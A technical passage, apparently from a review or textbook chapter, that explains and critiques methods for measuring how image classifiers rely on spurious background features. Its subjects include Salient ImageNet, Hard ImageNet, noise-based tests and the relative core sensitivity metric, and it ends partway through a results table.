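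Singla and colleagues took the evaluation photographs from ImageNet's training set because the official test set, with 50 images per class, is too small to provide many examples of each spurious feature. This creates a further problem, because most of the models that researchers want to test have already trained on those photographs and their labels. A standard ResNet-50 classifies 92.2% of the Salient ImageNet-1M test images correctly, whereas supervised ResNet-50s usually get between 75% and 81% on ordinary ImageNet test photographs.

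Some of this difference comes from how the test images were selected. They are the images in which the robust model's features are most active, so they probably include fewer small or hidden objects. The rest presumably comes from models having seen the images in training, which complicates comparisons with a zero-shot CLIP model that never trained on ImageNet's labels. A model may also keep its accuracy under noise more easily on a photograph it has seen before.

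### Neural PCA finds occasional features

Neuhaus and colleagues designed a method that is better at finding features like the snow in the invented drake example. For each photograph of a class, they calculate how much each neuron contributes to the class score. Singla and Feizi measure a neuron's importance by averaging these contributions, while Neuhaus and colleagues look at how the contributions vary from photograph to photograph.

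They use principal component analysis (PCA), a standard technique for finding the directions in which data vary most. Each direction, or component, is a weighted combination of neurons and is at right angles to all the others. The score of class $c$ for a photograph $x$ then becomes

$$s_c(x) = \bar{s}_c + \sum_l \alpha_l(x)$$

where $\bar{s}_c$ is the average score for the class and $\alpha_l(x)$ is the amount by which component $l$ raises or lowers the score of this photograph. If the water and the head each contribute about the same amount to every drake's score, they produce little variation. The snow contributes 1.8 in one photograph out of twenty and nothing in the others, so it moves from last place to first.

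A network with 2,048 neurons has 2,048 components per class, so Neuhaus and colleagues also have to select which ones to inspect. They take the 128 components with the most variation and generate an image for each, starting from plain grey and changing the pixels to increase $\alpha_l$. A person then inspects the ten components whose images the model most confidently assigns to the class.

Starting a feature attack from a grey image produces more informative images than starting from a photograph, because an attack on a photograph can only exaggerate what is already there. If the attack turns a grey image into a bird feeder with no bird, and the model confidently classifies the result as a hummingbird, the feeder alone is probably enough to trigger that prediction.

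The human work took about 13 hours. A machine learning researcher spent about 45 seconds on each class and marked 337 components as spurious. A second person reviewed these and removed 15, leaving 322. Requiring both people to agree avoids the narrow votes seen for groom. But nobody checked the unmarked components for spurious features that the first person had missed.

Neuhaus and colleagues found spurious features in several classes where Salient ImageNet has none, including plants for koala, twigs for indigo bunting (a small blue bird) and forest for mountain bike. They used a different robust model for these three classes, which may explain part of the difference. Their hummingbird comparison is fairer because it applies both methods to Singla and Feizi's own robust ResNet-50. The top five neurons respond to similar things and miss the bird feeder, which one of the top five components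 captures. On the same network, components also capture hands for king snake, and a bride, ceiling lights and trees for groom.

Salient ImageNet-1M reports spurious features for 357 classes. Neuhaus and colleagues report them for 233, so they find none for at least 124 of the 357. Their stricter definition probably accounts for some of these. PCA can produce duplicate components, as with English foxhound, where two of the five components respond to a white fence, although none of the top five neurons for that class does.

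### Finding features without robust neurons

Neural PCA still depends on the last layer of one robust network. SpurLens, a 2025 method, avoids this by prompting GPT-4 to propose spurious features for each class, which can include features for which a ResNet has no neuron. But like the older methods that relied on human guesses, it can't test a feature that nobody proposed, in this case one that GPT-4 leaves out.

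Sparse autoencoders are another option, especially for vision transformers. A sparse autoencoder is a small network trained to rewrite a layer's activations as a combination of features from a much larger set, with only a few active at a time. The aim is to separate things that share a neuron, such as sky and wires. Researchers can train one on the model they want to test, so the features would not have to come from a robust ResNet-50. People would still have to decide, class by class, which features are part of the object. Each model would also have its own list of features, so researchers would lose the common set of masks that lets them run the same test on every model.

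## Hard ImageNet and the classes with no core feature found

Fifteen classes in Salient ImageNet have no core masks, because workers labelled all five features inspected for each class as spurious. These classes are dog sled, howler monkey, seat belt, ski, sunglasses, swimming cap, balance beam, horizontal bar, patio, hockey puck, miniskirt, space bar, volleyball, baseball player and snorkel. The five neurons inspected for dog sled respond to dogs, trees and snow, and none responds to the sled.

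Noise tests that use core masks have to skip classes with no core feature found, even though context seems to matter a great deal in them. For *Hard ImageNet* (2022), Moayeri, Singla and Feizi supplied the missing masks by paying people to outline the objects by hand. The classes are "hard" because the object itself is difficult to learn, though accuracy on them can be high. After they retrained the last layer of a ResNet-50 to choose among the 15 classes, it classified 94.3% of the unaltered test photographs correctly.

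Moayeri and colleagues do not claim that these classes have the strongest spurious cues in ImageNet.

### Outlining the objects

Hard ImageNet has 19,097 training photographs and 750 validation photographs, split the same way as in ImageNet, so the validation photographs were not used to train ImageNet models. This avoids one of the problems with Salient ImageNet's test images.

About 50 Mechanical Turk workers drew the outlines. To qualify, each had to outline one photograph from every class and reach an overlap of at least 0.65 with a reference outline. The overlap is the area inside both outlines divided by the area inside at least one. Two outlines of equal size reach 0.65 when they share about 79% of their area.

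Moayeri and colleagues then mixed in photographs with known outlines, which made up 10% of the validation batches and 5% of the training batches. The mean overlap between the workers' outlines and the known ones was 0.76. They removed workers who did very badly and had others redo their outlines. Five workers outlined each validation photograph, and a pixel counted as part of the object if most of them had included it. A few outlines had almost no overlap with the merged result, so the vote corrected some serious mistakes. The training outlines had no such vote and are probably noisier.

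Workers earned 20 cents per outline. One outline per training photograph and five per validation photograph come to about $4,600 before bonuses. At that rate, outlining every ImageNet training photograph once would cost more than $250,000.

### Removing the object

With outlines, researchers can delete the object and see whether a network still predicts its class. Moayeri and colleagues did this in three ways:

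- They turned the object's pixels grey, which leaves its silhouette visible.
- They turned the whole bounding box grey, which hides the silhouette. (A bounding box is the smallest upright rectangle around the object.)
- They filled the bounding box with a neighbouring piece of the photograph, repeating the piece if it was too small.

A DeiT choosing among all 1,000 ImageNet classes still predicted the original class for more than half of the photographs under each method. For comparison, the researchers used RIVAL10, a set of outlined photographs from 20 more ordinary ImageNet classes, where the rate was several times lower. They also tested two other transformers, Swin and ConViT, and two convolutional networks, DenseNet-161 and VGG16:

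| Network | Photographs | Object intact | Object greyed | Box greyed | Box filled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Swin | Hard ImageNet | 80.6% | 61.2% | 60.0% | 59.3% |
| Swin | RIVAL10 | 87.0% | 30.1% | 25.2% | 18.5% |
| ConViT | Hard ImageNet | 79.9% | 60.1% | 60.0% | 55.9% |
| ConViT | RIVAL10 | 85.7% | 21.6% | 25.3% | 16.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | Hard ImageNet | 57.7% | 37.1% | 30.1% | 29.7% |
| DenseNet-161 | RIVAL10 | 78.7% | 7.6% | 3.0% | 2.7% |
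| VGG16 | Hard ImageNet | 71.8% | 46.6% | 41.4% | 42.9% |
| VGG16 | RIVAL10 | 76.7% | 6.9% | 3.0% | 3.4% |

The object's silhouette explains little of the accuracy that classifiers keep when the object is greyed out. On Hard ImageNet, greying out the object's whole bounding box, which also hides the silhouette, lowered accuracy by at most 7 more percentage points.

The comparison with RIVAL10 is not entirely fair, because RIVAL10's objects fill more of the picture and removing their bounding boxes also removes more of the context. But networks still reach 30% to 60% accuracy on Hard ImageNet without the object, while random guessing among 1,000 classes would be right only 0.1% of the time, so the context is very informative.

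### Noise and saliency maps

The second test leaves the object in place and adds noise to either the object or the background. Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS) compares the two drops in accuracy, and is negative when background noise reduces accuracy more. The four networks in the table had RFS values between −0.53 and −0.01 on Hard ImageNet, compared with 0.31 to 0.80 on RIVAL10.

Object size affects this test too. When every pixel gets noise of the same strength, a small object receives much less total noise than the large background around it. Moayeri and colleagues therefore ran another version with equal total noise in both regions, which makes the noise on small objects stronger. Hard ImageNet usually still had the lower RFS, except in networks with a retrained last layer at low noise levels, where the two datasets had similar values.

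The removal and noise tests identify the same classes as more dependent on context, but they rank the networks differently. Swin was the most accurate of the four networks after the object was removed, which suggests that it relied most on context, but it also had the highest RFS on Hard ImageNet, which suggests that it relied least. VGG16 had the lowest RFS, yet it lost more accuracy than either transformer when the object was removed. Perhaps grey patches affect the transformers less, in which case the removal test partly measures tolerance of strange images.

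For the third test, Moayeri and colleagues used GradCAM, which estimates how much each part of an image contributed to a prediction. They kept the regions that scored above 0.5 and measured their overlap with the object's outline. The overlap was 18% on Hard ImageNet and 44% on RIVAL10 for DenseNet-161, and 22% and 36% for ConViT. In some of the worst cases, GradCAM highlighted the dogs in front of a sled, the legs below a miniskirt or the keys around a space bar.

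This is the weakest of the three tests, because low overlap is hard to avoid when objects are small. If an object fills one cell of a coarse grid and the highlighted region covers that cell and three of its neighbours, the overlap is only 25%, even though the region includes the whole object. GradCAM may also work poorly on some networks. Swin's overlap on RIVAL10 was only 7%, although the removal test suggests that it uses the objects there.

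### Small objects at the edge of the picture

Moayeri and colleagues suggest that networks rely on context in these classes because the objects are small and off-centre. Hockey pucks and swimming caps are small. Skis and space bars are long and thin, so any square picture of one includes a lot of background. Snorkels and balance beams usually appear with something much larger, such as a swimmer or a gymnast.

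Standard preprocessing adds to the problem because it shrinks each photograph and keeps only a central square before the network classifies it. This crop never removed more than about a quarter of a RIVAL10 object, but it sometimes removed a Hard ImageNet object completely. If this also happens during training, the network learns the label "puck" from an image that shows only the ice rink.

Size and position don't explain every class, since howler monkeys and baseball players are fairly large and central in their images. Moayeri and colleagues conjecture that their surroundings are easy to recognise, because the monkeys usually appear in dense foliage and the players on green grass and brown dirt.

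*Corner Cases* covered all 1,000 ImageNet classes and found that small and off-centre objects tend to appear with strong background cues. The researchers scored each class by how much of the image its objects' bounding boxes cover and how close the boxes are to the centre. Balance beam had the smallest objects, and volleyball had the least centred. The researchers then erased the objects, used software to fill the holes with plausible background, and measured how often ConvNeXt, a recent convolutional network, still predicted the class. This rate correlated only weakly with object size and position. Snorkel and volleyball were among the classes that depended most on context, as were bobsled, gondola and canoe, which are not in Hard ImageNet.

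### Changing size and position directly

Classes differ in more than object size, so a correlation across classes can't isolate the effect of size. To do that, researchers have to change the size of the same object. *SI-Score* (Yung, Romijnders and colleagues, 2021) used synthetic images that vary an object's size, location and rotation. Hard-Spurious-ImageNet, which *Corner Cases* introduced in 2025, also varies whether the background suits the object.

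The researchers cut out each object's bounding box and filled the hole with generated background. They resized the cut-out to a square 56, 84 or 112 pixels wide and pasted it into a 224-pixel image, where it covers 1/16, 9/64 or 1/4 of the area. They placed the object in the centre or the top right corner, on its own background or one from another class. This gives 12 groups, each with 50 test images per class.

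| Network | Object width | Own background, centre | Own background, corner | Other background, centre | Other background, corner |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ConvNeXt-Base | 112 | 79.8% | 76.5% | 67.4% | 60.9% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 84 | 74.4% | 70.1% | 50.8% | 46.5% |
| ConvNeXt-Base | 56 | 59.6% | 50.1% | 20.2% | 15.0% |
| ResNet-50 | 112 | 72.4% | 70.2% | 55.9% | 55.6% |
| ResNet-50 | 84 | 62.2% | 56.8% | 23.4% | 24.2% |
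| ResNet-50 | 56 | 45.8% | 36.7% | 11.8% | 6.8% |

Shrinking an object also removes detail, so accuracy would fall even if networks ignored context. It is fairer to compare backgrounds at the same object size. For ConvNeXt with a centred object, the wrong background lowered accuracy by 12 percentage points at the largest size, 24 at the middle size and 39 at the smallest. Context therefore matters much more when the object is small. Moving the object to the corner had a smaller effect.

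A second version of the dataset pairs nine dog breeds and a box turtle with backgrounds from classes that depend strongly on context, such as snorkel and volleyball. ConvNeXt correctly classified 45.4% of large, centred objects but only 1.0% of the smallest ones in the corner.

Higher clean accuracy did not guarantee higher accuracy on objects shown against another class's background. Training a ResNet-50 on heavily altered images raised its clean accuracy from 76.1% to 80.3%, but lowered its accuracy on the largest objects placed in the corner of such a background from 46.6% to 36.4%.

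These images are unnatural in ways that may exaggerate the effect. The cut-outs are rectangles that include a little of the original scene, and resizing them to squares distorts them. The software also left some objects in the backgrounds because nobody had annotated them. An object's own background may therefore still show another object of the same kind, which would make the network's task easier.

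### How group-robustness methods fared

*Corner Cases* tested two group-robustness methods, which are meant to improve accuracy on the groups of images where a network does worst. Just Train Twice trains a network, finds the training images it gets wrong, and trains again with those images repeated many times. Deep Feature Reweighting keeps the network's features and retrains only the last layer, using equal numbers of images from every group.

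The researchers first sorted the 12 groups into three sets of four. The easy groups have medium or large objects on their own backgrounds, and the hard groups have small or medium objects on other backgrounds. The rest are medium. To imitate ImageNet, where large and centred objects are the norm, they took 320 of the 400 training images per class from the easy groups. These are the results for a ResNet-50:

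| Further training | Easy | Medium | Hard |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 65.4% | 48.5% | 16.5% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 74.8% | 66.7% | 57.6% |
| Just Train Twice | 60.9% | 53.1% | 46.5% |
| Deep Feature Reweighting | 72.5% | 65.7% | 59.8% |
| Ordinary fine-tuning, equal groups | 75.1% | 68.5% | 62.2% |

Just Train Twice did worse than ordinary fine-tuning on every set. Deep Feature Reweighting gained about two points on the hard groups and lost some accuracy elsewhere. On a second network, ConvNeXt-Tiny, it did worse than ordinary fine-tuning even on the hard groups (61.7% compared with 63.5%). For the ResNet-50, ordinary fine-tuning on equal numbers of images from all 12 groups gave the best results. Engineers who can collect or make such images may not need a special method, but they often don't know which combinations are missing.

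The large gain from fine-tuning could have two explanations besides better object recognition. Each class's mismatched backgrounds seem to come from a single other class, so if the training images used the same pairings, a network could learn to associate each class with its new background. The network may also get used to small, pasted rectangles.

One result suggests the second explanation matters more. Fine-tuning ConvNeXt-Tiny on the easy groups alone, where every object is on its own background, raised its accuracy on the hard groups from 29.2% to 51.4%, about two thirds of the gain from fine-tuning on the full mixture. It could not have learned new pairings of object and background from these images, so much of its original failure was probably due to the unfamiliar format.

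### Whether predicting from context is a mistake

It may be unfair to penalize a network for predicting an object's class after the object has been removed from the photograph, because a classifier must output one of 1,000 labels and none of them is "no object". If the picture shows a gymnast in mid-air above a grey strip, "balance beam" is a sensible answer, and a person would probably give it too.

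Moayeri and colleagues acknowledged this objection and also measured how much probability the networks gave to the original class, rather than only counting predictions, since a network should at least become less confident when the object is gone. The probability fell much less on Hard ImageNet than on RIVAL10, in line with the accuracy results. This only partly answers the objection, because a high probability is also reasonable when nearly every training photograph with that context had that label.

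Models that can answer "no" provide a better check. *SpurLens* asked three models that process both images and text whether the object was present in Hard ImageNet photographs, after deleting the patches that contained it. The models wrongly said yes for 31.5% to 50.2% of the photographs with strong spurious cues, and for 20.4% to 37.2% of those with weak ones. So the errors don't depend on a forced choice. But the deleted patches probably confused the models as well. The same models said yes for only 9.0% to 18.4% of ordinary photographs that showed a spurious cue without the object, though these came from a broader set of ImageNet classes.

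Janouskova, Gavrus and Matas (2024), in *Bringing the Context Back into Object Recognition, Robustly*, defend the use of context more directly. They object to dismissing frequent combinations of object and background as "spurious correlations", because some objects are hard to identify without their surroundings. On Hard ImageNet, a network they trained only on backgrounds was 97.8% accurate, compared with 97.3% for one trained on whole photographs. The background images had holes where the objects had been, and the shape and position of these holes probably helped the network. Combining the predictions of a background network and an object network raised accuracy to 99.0%.

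Whether such an inference is acceptable depends on what the classifier is for, as with the matchstick outside the frame. A system that checks whether passengers are wearing seat belts has to detect when the belt is missing, so it can't treat the car seat or the passenger's chest as evidence of a belt.

Even if the inference is sound, we can't tell from a correct answer whether a network recognises the object when context alone is enough to get the answer right. Janouskova and colleagues tested SigLIP2, a recent image-text model, as a zero-shot classifier on the 15 classes. It correctly classified 93.5% of the photographs with the object masked out and 92.8% of the photographs cropped to the object. The removal test alone would have made it look as if the model had learned only the context.

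To separate the two abilities, Janouskova and colleagues collected 226 photographs of the objects in unusual places, such as a volleyball on snow. The accuracy of the network they had trained on whole photographs fell from 97.3% on the ordinary test photographs to 81.3% on this set. SigLIP2's accuracy rose slightly, from 95.3% to 96.2%.

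## Measuring reliance by adding noise to a region

Noise tests infer what a model uses from the accuracy it loses when researchers disturb a region. Singla and colleagues spell out the reasoning, which amounts to a short argument:

1. If a model doesn't use the content of a region, noise in that region leaves its accuracy unchanged.
2. Noise in this region lowered the model's accuracy.
3. Therefore, the model uses the content of this region.

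Only the first premise is open to doubt, since the argument is valid and the second premise is an observation. Noise adds something to the image as well as removing information, but the first premise assumes that it only removes information. ResNet-50 averages each neuron's responses over the whole image, so if speckles in the sky excite a neuron that counts towards "window screen", the prediction could change even though it never depended on the sky.

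Unchanged accuracy is weaker evidence about reliance than a drop in accuracy, because a model that uses the region may still recognise its content under the noise or classify the image correctly from the rest of it.

Comparing the effects of noise on two regions is more reliable than testing one region. If noise on the water harms the classification of a duck far more than similar noise on the duck's head, the classifier's general sensitivity to noise can't fully explain the harm.

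### Adding noise through a mask

Singla and Feizi corrupt an image $x$ like this:

$$x^* = x + \sigma\,(z \odot m)$$

Here $m$ is the mask and $z$ is an array of random numbers drawn from a bell curve with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. The symbol $\odot$ multiplies each random number by the mask's value at the same place, so the noise has full strength where the mask is 1 and disappears where it is 0. The number $\sigma$ sets the overall strength. Their usual value is 0.25, which is a quarter of the brightness range if pixel values run from 0 to 1.

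Adding noise to the region has advantages over filling it with black. Standard networks never saw black patches in training, so a black patch might lower accuracy because it is unfamiliar, not because the feature is gone. Noise preserves the content of the image, which helps when a mask covers some of the wrong pixels, and real cameras produce noise of this kind.

Other work supports the worry about black patches. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) found that masking any small part of an image can make convolutional networks predict the wrong class. The networks seem to respond to the masking pattern. The textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) reprints an example in which a ResNet-50 labels a partly masked flatworm as a crossword, a jigsaw puzzle or a cliff dwelling. A small ViT either keeps its original label or gives one that fits what is still visible.

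Blacking out an object also leaves a hole the shape of the object. *Are We Recognizing the Jaguar or Its Background?* (2026), a paper on software that identifies individual jaguars, warns that such a hole can reveal the animal's pose and the framing of the photograph. The paper's test fills the hole with generated background.

Adding noise to a region doesn't leave a hole in the image, but it preserves the region's content, so it doesn't show how a model would perform without the feature. Singla and Feizi chose $\sigma = 0.25$ because people can still see what is in the picture at that noise level, and they would expect a model's prediction to stay the same. The test therefore measures how much a model's performance drops when noise damages a region.

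### The first results

Singla and Feizi first added noise to one feature at a time, using its top 65 photographs. For drake, the standard ResNet-50 lost 41.5 and 46.2 percentage points of accuracy for the two spurious features, and 0, 1.5 and 4.6 points for the three core ones. Each photograph accounts for about 1.5 points, so the smallest drop for a spurious feature equals 27 photographs and the largest drop for a core feature equals 3.

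Some of the noise aimed at the water probably spilled onto the duck, but this can't easily explain the result, because noise aimed at the duck itself had so little effect.

Drake is an unusually clear case because every spurious feature mattered more than every core feature. Singla and Feizi found 34 classes, out of the 93 with a spurious feature, in which the loss from some spurious feature exceeded the loss from some core feature by at least 20 points. This condition is much weaker because a single pair of features can meet it.

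To summarise a whole model, they defined two averages, each named after the region that stays intact:

- *Core accuracy* is accuracy with noise on the spurious features. For each class, they took the photographs that rank in the top 65 for at least one spurious feature. If a photograph had several spurious masks, they merged them by keeping the highest value at each pixel.
- *Spurious accuracy* is accuracy with noise on the core features. They calculated it in the same way from the core masks and the photographs that have them.

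A model that recognises objects by their own parts should have high core accuracy and low spurious accuracy. Singla and Feizi tested four supervised convolutional networks: ResNet-50, Wide ResNet-50-2, EfficientNet-B4 and EfficientNet-B7. At every noise level, noise on spurious features reduced each network's accuracy about as much as noise on core features did. They concluded that none of the four distinguishes much between the two kinds of feature.

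Some classes with equal accuracy on unaltered images differed greatly once noise was added to their spurious features. One network classified every unaltered photograph of an ostrich or a triumphal arch correctly. With noise at $\sigma = 2$ on the spurious features, its accuracy was about 40% for the arch and almost 0% for the ostrich. Noise that strong presumably destroys whatever lies under the mask, including any part of the ostrich that the mask covers by mistake.

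### Why the follow-up rebuilt the measure

The finding about the four networks did not hold up. Singla and colleagues returned to the measure in 2022 and found three faults in it.

The two accuracies came from different photographs. In the first dataset, only 93 classes had a spurious feature, while 229 had a core feature. Even within a class, the photographs where a spurious feature such as water is strongest are not the ones where a core feature such as the head is clearest. Core accuracy is also the less reliable measure, because it depends on adding noise to the spurious regions, and the spurious masks were less reliable than the core masks. The masks could also overlap, so noise meant for the context could fall on the object.

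The new version uses only photographs with at least one core mask, which come from 985 classes, and measures both accuracies on the same photographs. Instead of using the spurious masks, Singla and colleagues merge each photograph's core masks into one, enlarge it, and treat everything outside it as context.

They enlarge the mask because core masks often miss part of the object. The procedure, called dilation, replaces each value in the mask with the highest value in the 5-by-5 square of pixels around it:

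$$[\mathrm{dil}(m)]_{p,q} = \max_{u,v \in \{-2,\dots,2\}} m_{p+u,\,q+v}$$

Each round spreads the bright areas by two pixels in every direction. After 15 rounds they have spread by 30 pixels, in an image 224 pixels wide. If $\tilde{c}$ is the dilated mask, the two kinds of corrupted image are

$$x + \sigma\,(z \odot (1-\tilde{c})) \quad\text{and}\quad x + \sigma\,(z \odot \tilde{c})$$

Adding noise to the context gives core accuracy, while adding it to the core region gives spurious accuracy. The noised areas now overlap only slightly. Some overlap remains because a pixel with a mask value of 0.5 receives half-strength noise in both images.

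With this version and $\sigma = 0.25$, the average result changed completely. The standard ResNet-50 classified 92.22% of the unaltered photographs correctly. Context noise lowered this by 7.75 points, to 84.47%, while core noise lowered it by 34.64 points, to 57.59%. Core noise lowered accuracy more than context noise did in all 42 models tested.

Singla and colleagues changed the classes, the photographs and the masks together, so it is hard to say which change made the difference. Dilating the masks pushes the result in this direction on its own, since it moves pixels from the context to the core region. It also blurs the distinction the labels were meant to draw. Fingers under a band aid lie right next to it, so a mask that spreads by 30 pixels probably covers some of them. The test would then count damage to the fingers as damage to the band aid.

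A good average can also hide severe cases. Singla and colleagues still ran the older test on single spurious features, and adding noise to one background feature for the loggerhead turtle class lowered the ResNet-50's accuracy from 95.4% to 16.9%.

### Relative core sensitivity

The ResNet-50's core accuracy exceeds its spurious accuracy by 26.88 points. This gap is a natural measure of how much more the core region matters, but it isn't comparable between models. A network that is robust to noise might score 95% with context noise and 91% with core noise. Its gap is only 4 points because noise of this strength has little effect on its accuracy, whichever region it is added to.

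Relative core sensitivity (RCS) therefore divides the gap by the largest gap the model could have had. Let $a_C$ be core accuracy, $a_S$ spurious accuracy and $\bar{a}$ their mean, which stands for the model's general tolerance of noise. If we hold the mean fixed, we can widen the gap only by raising $a_C$ and lowering $a_S$ by the same amount, until one of them reaches its limit:

- If $\bar{a}$ is at least one half, $a_C$ reaches 1 first. Then $a_S = 2\bar{a} - 1$, and the gap is $2(1-\bar{a})$.
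- If $\bar{a}$ is at most one half, $a_S$ reaches 0 first. Then $a_C = 2\bar{a}$, and the gap is $2\bar{a}$.

In both cases the largest gap is twice the smaller of $\bar{a}$ and $1-\bar{a}$, so

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{a_C - a_S}{2\min(\bar{a},\,1-\bar{a})}$$

The ResNet-50 scored 84.47% and 57.59%, a gap of 26.88 points and a mean of 71.03%. The largest possible gap with that mean is 57.94 points, between scores of 100% and 42.06%. Dividing 26.88 by 57.94 gives an RCS of 0.464. The scale runs from −1 to 1, and 0 means that noise lowers accuracy equally in both regions.

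We can also see this geometrically by plotting spurious accuracy on the horizontal axis and core accuracy on the vertical axis. Models with no preference lie on the diagonal, and RCS is a model's distance above it divided by the greatest distance possible for a model with the same mean accuracy.

Relative foreground sensitivity (RFS), the score reported for Hard ImageNet, is the same ratio calculated with hand-drawn outlines. Moayeri and colleagues introduced it on RIVAL10, where they averaged over seven noise levels, from about 0.12 to 0.82, and repeated each test ten times. They also defined a version for single photographs, which uses the model's probability for the correct class instead of accuracy.

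RFS uses exact outlines, but its dataset, RIVAL10, groups photographs from 20 ImageNet classes into ten broad ones, so researchers first have to fit a new final layer to each model. Singla and colleagues warn that this may change which features a model uses, since telling a dog from a ship doesn't require the features that distinguish two breeds of dog. RCS tests ImageNet models without modifying them and uses about 227,000 photographs, compared with about 5,000 for RFS, but errors in the activation maps affect its results.

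### RCS as a comparison of errors

The formula becomes easier to interpret if we count errors. Let $e_C = 1 - a_C$ be the error rate with context noise and $e_S = 1 - a_S$ the error rate with core noise. The gap $a_C - a_S$ is then $e_S - e_C$. When the mean accuracy is above one half, the denominator is $2(1-\bar{a})$, which is just the sum of the two error rates. So

$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{e_S - e_C}{e_S + e_C}$$

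The ResNet-50 misclassifies 15.53% of photographs with context noise and 42.41% with core noise, and the formula again gives an RCS of 0.464. An RCS of this size means the model makes about 2.7 times as many errors with core noise as with context noise.

However, some of these errors have nothing to do with the noise. Write $b$ for the model's error rate on clean images, and $d_C$ and $d_S$ for the accuracy it loses from context noise and core noise. Then

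$$\mathrm{RCS} = \frac{d_S - d_C}{2b + d_S + d_C}$$

The clean errors cancel in the numerator but count twice in the denominator, so they bring RCS closer to zero. The ResNet-50 has a clean error rate of 7.78%. If the denominator left out these errors, its score would be 0.63 instead of 0.46.

When mean accuracy is below one half, the distortion runs the other way. The denominator is then the sum of the two accuracies, so a model with fewer correct answers to begin with gets a higher score. Suppose several models all lose exactly what the ResNet-50 loses, 7.75 and 34.63 points, but differ in clean accuracy:

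| Clean accuracy | Core accuracy | Spurious accuracy | RCS |
|---|---|---|---|
| 92.22% | 84.47% | 57.59% | 0.46 |
| 77% | 69.25% | 42.37% | 0.30 |
| 50% | 42.25% | 15.37% | 0.47 |

Under the noise argument, these models depend on the two regions equally, but the middle one appears to rely on context much more. In the published results, 39 of the 42 models have a mean accuracy above one half, so the usual effect is to lower the scores of less accurate models. This is a particular concern for zero-shot CLIP models, which make more errors on these photographs even without added noise.

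### Larger regions receive more noise

*Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy* (2026), which still uses RFS, reports that objects fill only 13.96% of the average Hard ImageNet photograph. The context therefore has about six times as many pixels as the object, and it receives about 2.5 times as much noise, measured by the $\ell_2$ norm (the square root of the summed squared changes).

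The usual reply, as with Hard ImageNet, is to repeat the test with equal total noise. Moayeri and colleagues did this on RIVAL10 at eight noise levels and found nearly identical trends across models. Singla and Feizi did it for 15 of their 34 striking classes and also reported similar trends, but their detailed results are more mixed. They strengthened the noise on the core feature until its total matched or slightly exceeded that on the spurious one. Each row here compares one core feature with one spurious feature:

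| Class | Loss from core noise, $\sigma = 0.25$ | Loss from core noise, matched total | Loss from spurious noise, $\sigma = 0.25$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ostrich | 0.0 | 6.2 | 20.0 |
| Ringlet (a butterfly) | 0.0 | 7.7 | 36.9 |
| Bulbul | 4.6 | 29.2 | 27.7 |
| Jacamar | 0.0 | 38.5 | 21.5 |
| Coucal | 0.0 | 41.5 | 27.7 |
| House finch | 3.1 | 60.0 | 24.6 |

In three of the 15 classes the core feature now mattered more, and in bulbul the core and spurious features mattered about equally. The other 11, including band aid and drake, kept the original order. Drake did so because its core losses rose only to between 7.7 and 16.9 points.

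Using the same noise strength per pixel gives a smaller region less noise in total, but matching the totals means giving it stronger noise at each pixel. To match the totals for the house finch's smaller core region, Singla and Feizi had to raise $\sigma$ from 0.25 to 0.4, which may hide details that weaker noise leaves visible. A result is more convincing if it holds under both methods, as the result for drake does.

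Region size matters less when researchers compare models on the same photographs, because the regions are the same for every model. It can raise or lower all the scores together, but it has less effect on how the models rank.

### Differences in noise tolerance

Dividing by the largest possible gap is meant to remove differences in general noise tolerance. It makes the scores of very tolerant models comparable in scale, but it doesn't remove the effect of fragility. If noise anywhere in the image causes a model to make extra errors, those errors raise both $e_C$ and $e_S$ and pull RCS towards zero, as errors on clean images do. Moayeri and colleagues accept that their normalisation probably can't control for every difference between models.

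Moayeri and colleagues found that the RFS of transformers rises as the noise gets stronger, while that of ResNets stays roughly constant. Singla and colleagues used only $\sigma = 0.25$, so their models might rank differently at another noise level.

At the other extreme, the score becomes unstable when a model is nearly perfect under both kinds of noise, because the denominator is then close to zero. The largest DeiT is 94.62% accurate with context noise and 91.61% accurate with core noise, which gives an RCS of 0.22. If its accuracy with context noise were one point higher, its RCS would be 0.31. The same change would raise the ResNet-50's RCS only from 0.46 to 0.49.

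With so many test photographs, chance is unlikely to shift the average by a full point, but a small difference in how researchers prepare the images might. Stronger noise would produce enough errors in such models to compare, which is one reason to prefer several noise levels.

### Noise is unfamiliar too

Standard networks have not trained on photographs with a noisy background and a clean object. Accuracy may therefore fall because the odd-looking region distracts the model, even if the model does not use that region in ordinary photographs. Singla and Feizi rejected black patches because networks had not trained on them, and the same objection applies to adding noise to one region.

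*Decomposition of Evidence, Contradiction, and Fragility in Perturbation Responses* (2026) gives evidence that a prediction can be sensitive to damage to the background without relying on the background. The study counts a prediction as reliant if using a background from a random class, instead of one from the object's own class, changes the prediction or lowers the probability of the correct class by at least 0.20. Among images where the background's final effect was negligible (below 0.02), some predictions were still sensitive to other kinds of damage to the background. A noise test alone would count these predictions as reliant on the background.

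Comparing the two regions partly addresses this objection, because noise is equally unfamiliar in both. The comparison is more reliable within a single model than across architectures, since the flatworm example suggests that convolutional networks and transformers react differently to strange patches. Noise is milder than masking, so the difference may not be as large, but it could still affect a comparison between the two families.

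### Photographs the models have already seen

RIVAL10's test photographs, like those of Salient ImageNet, overlap with ImageNet's training photographs. Moayeri and colleagues acknowledge this and say they want to understand what information models use, not to measure accuracy. This is reasonable, but if noise affects a model less on photographs it was trained on, both losses will be smaller than on new photographs.

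Singla and colleagues also trained ResNet-50s on the part of Salient ImageNet-1M outside the test set, which gives a rough check. The figures for these newly trained networks are averages over four runs:

| | Standard ResNet-50 | Newly trained ResNet-50 |
|---|---|---|
| Test photographs seen in training | Yes | No |
| Clean accuracy | 92.22% | 74.37% |
| Core accuracy | 84.47% | 52.02% |
| Spurious accuracy | 57.59% | 12.12% |
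| RCS | 0.464 | 0.624 |
| Gap divided by the sum of the two losses | 0.63 | 0.47 |

The losses are much larger on unseen photographs, as we would expect if familiarity helps. But the new networks also trained for only 15 passes through the data, without the random cropping that normally makes networks more robust, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of familiarity.

The last two rows rank the networks differently by how much they rely on the object. RCS is higher for the new network, although context noise lowers its accuracy by almost three times as many points as the standard network's. The new network's mean accuracy under noise is only 32%, and below 50%, lower accuracy raises RCS. If we divide the gap by the accuracy each network lost, the standard network scores higher. RCS is therefore unreliable for comparing two models when one has a mean above 50% and the other below it.

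### Core accuracy above clean accuracy

Four of the 42 models appear to do better with noise on the context than without it:

| Model | Clean accuracy | Core accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| EfficientNet-B4 | 87.18% | 91.16% |
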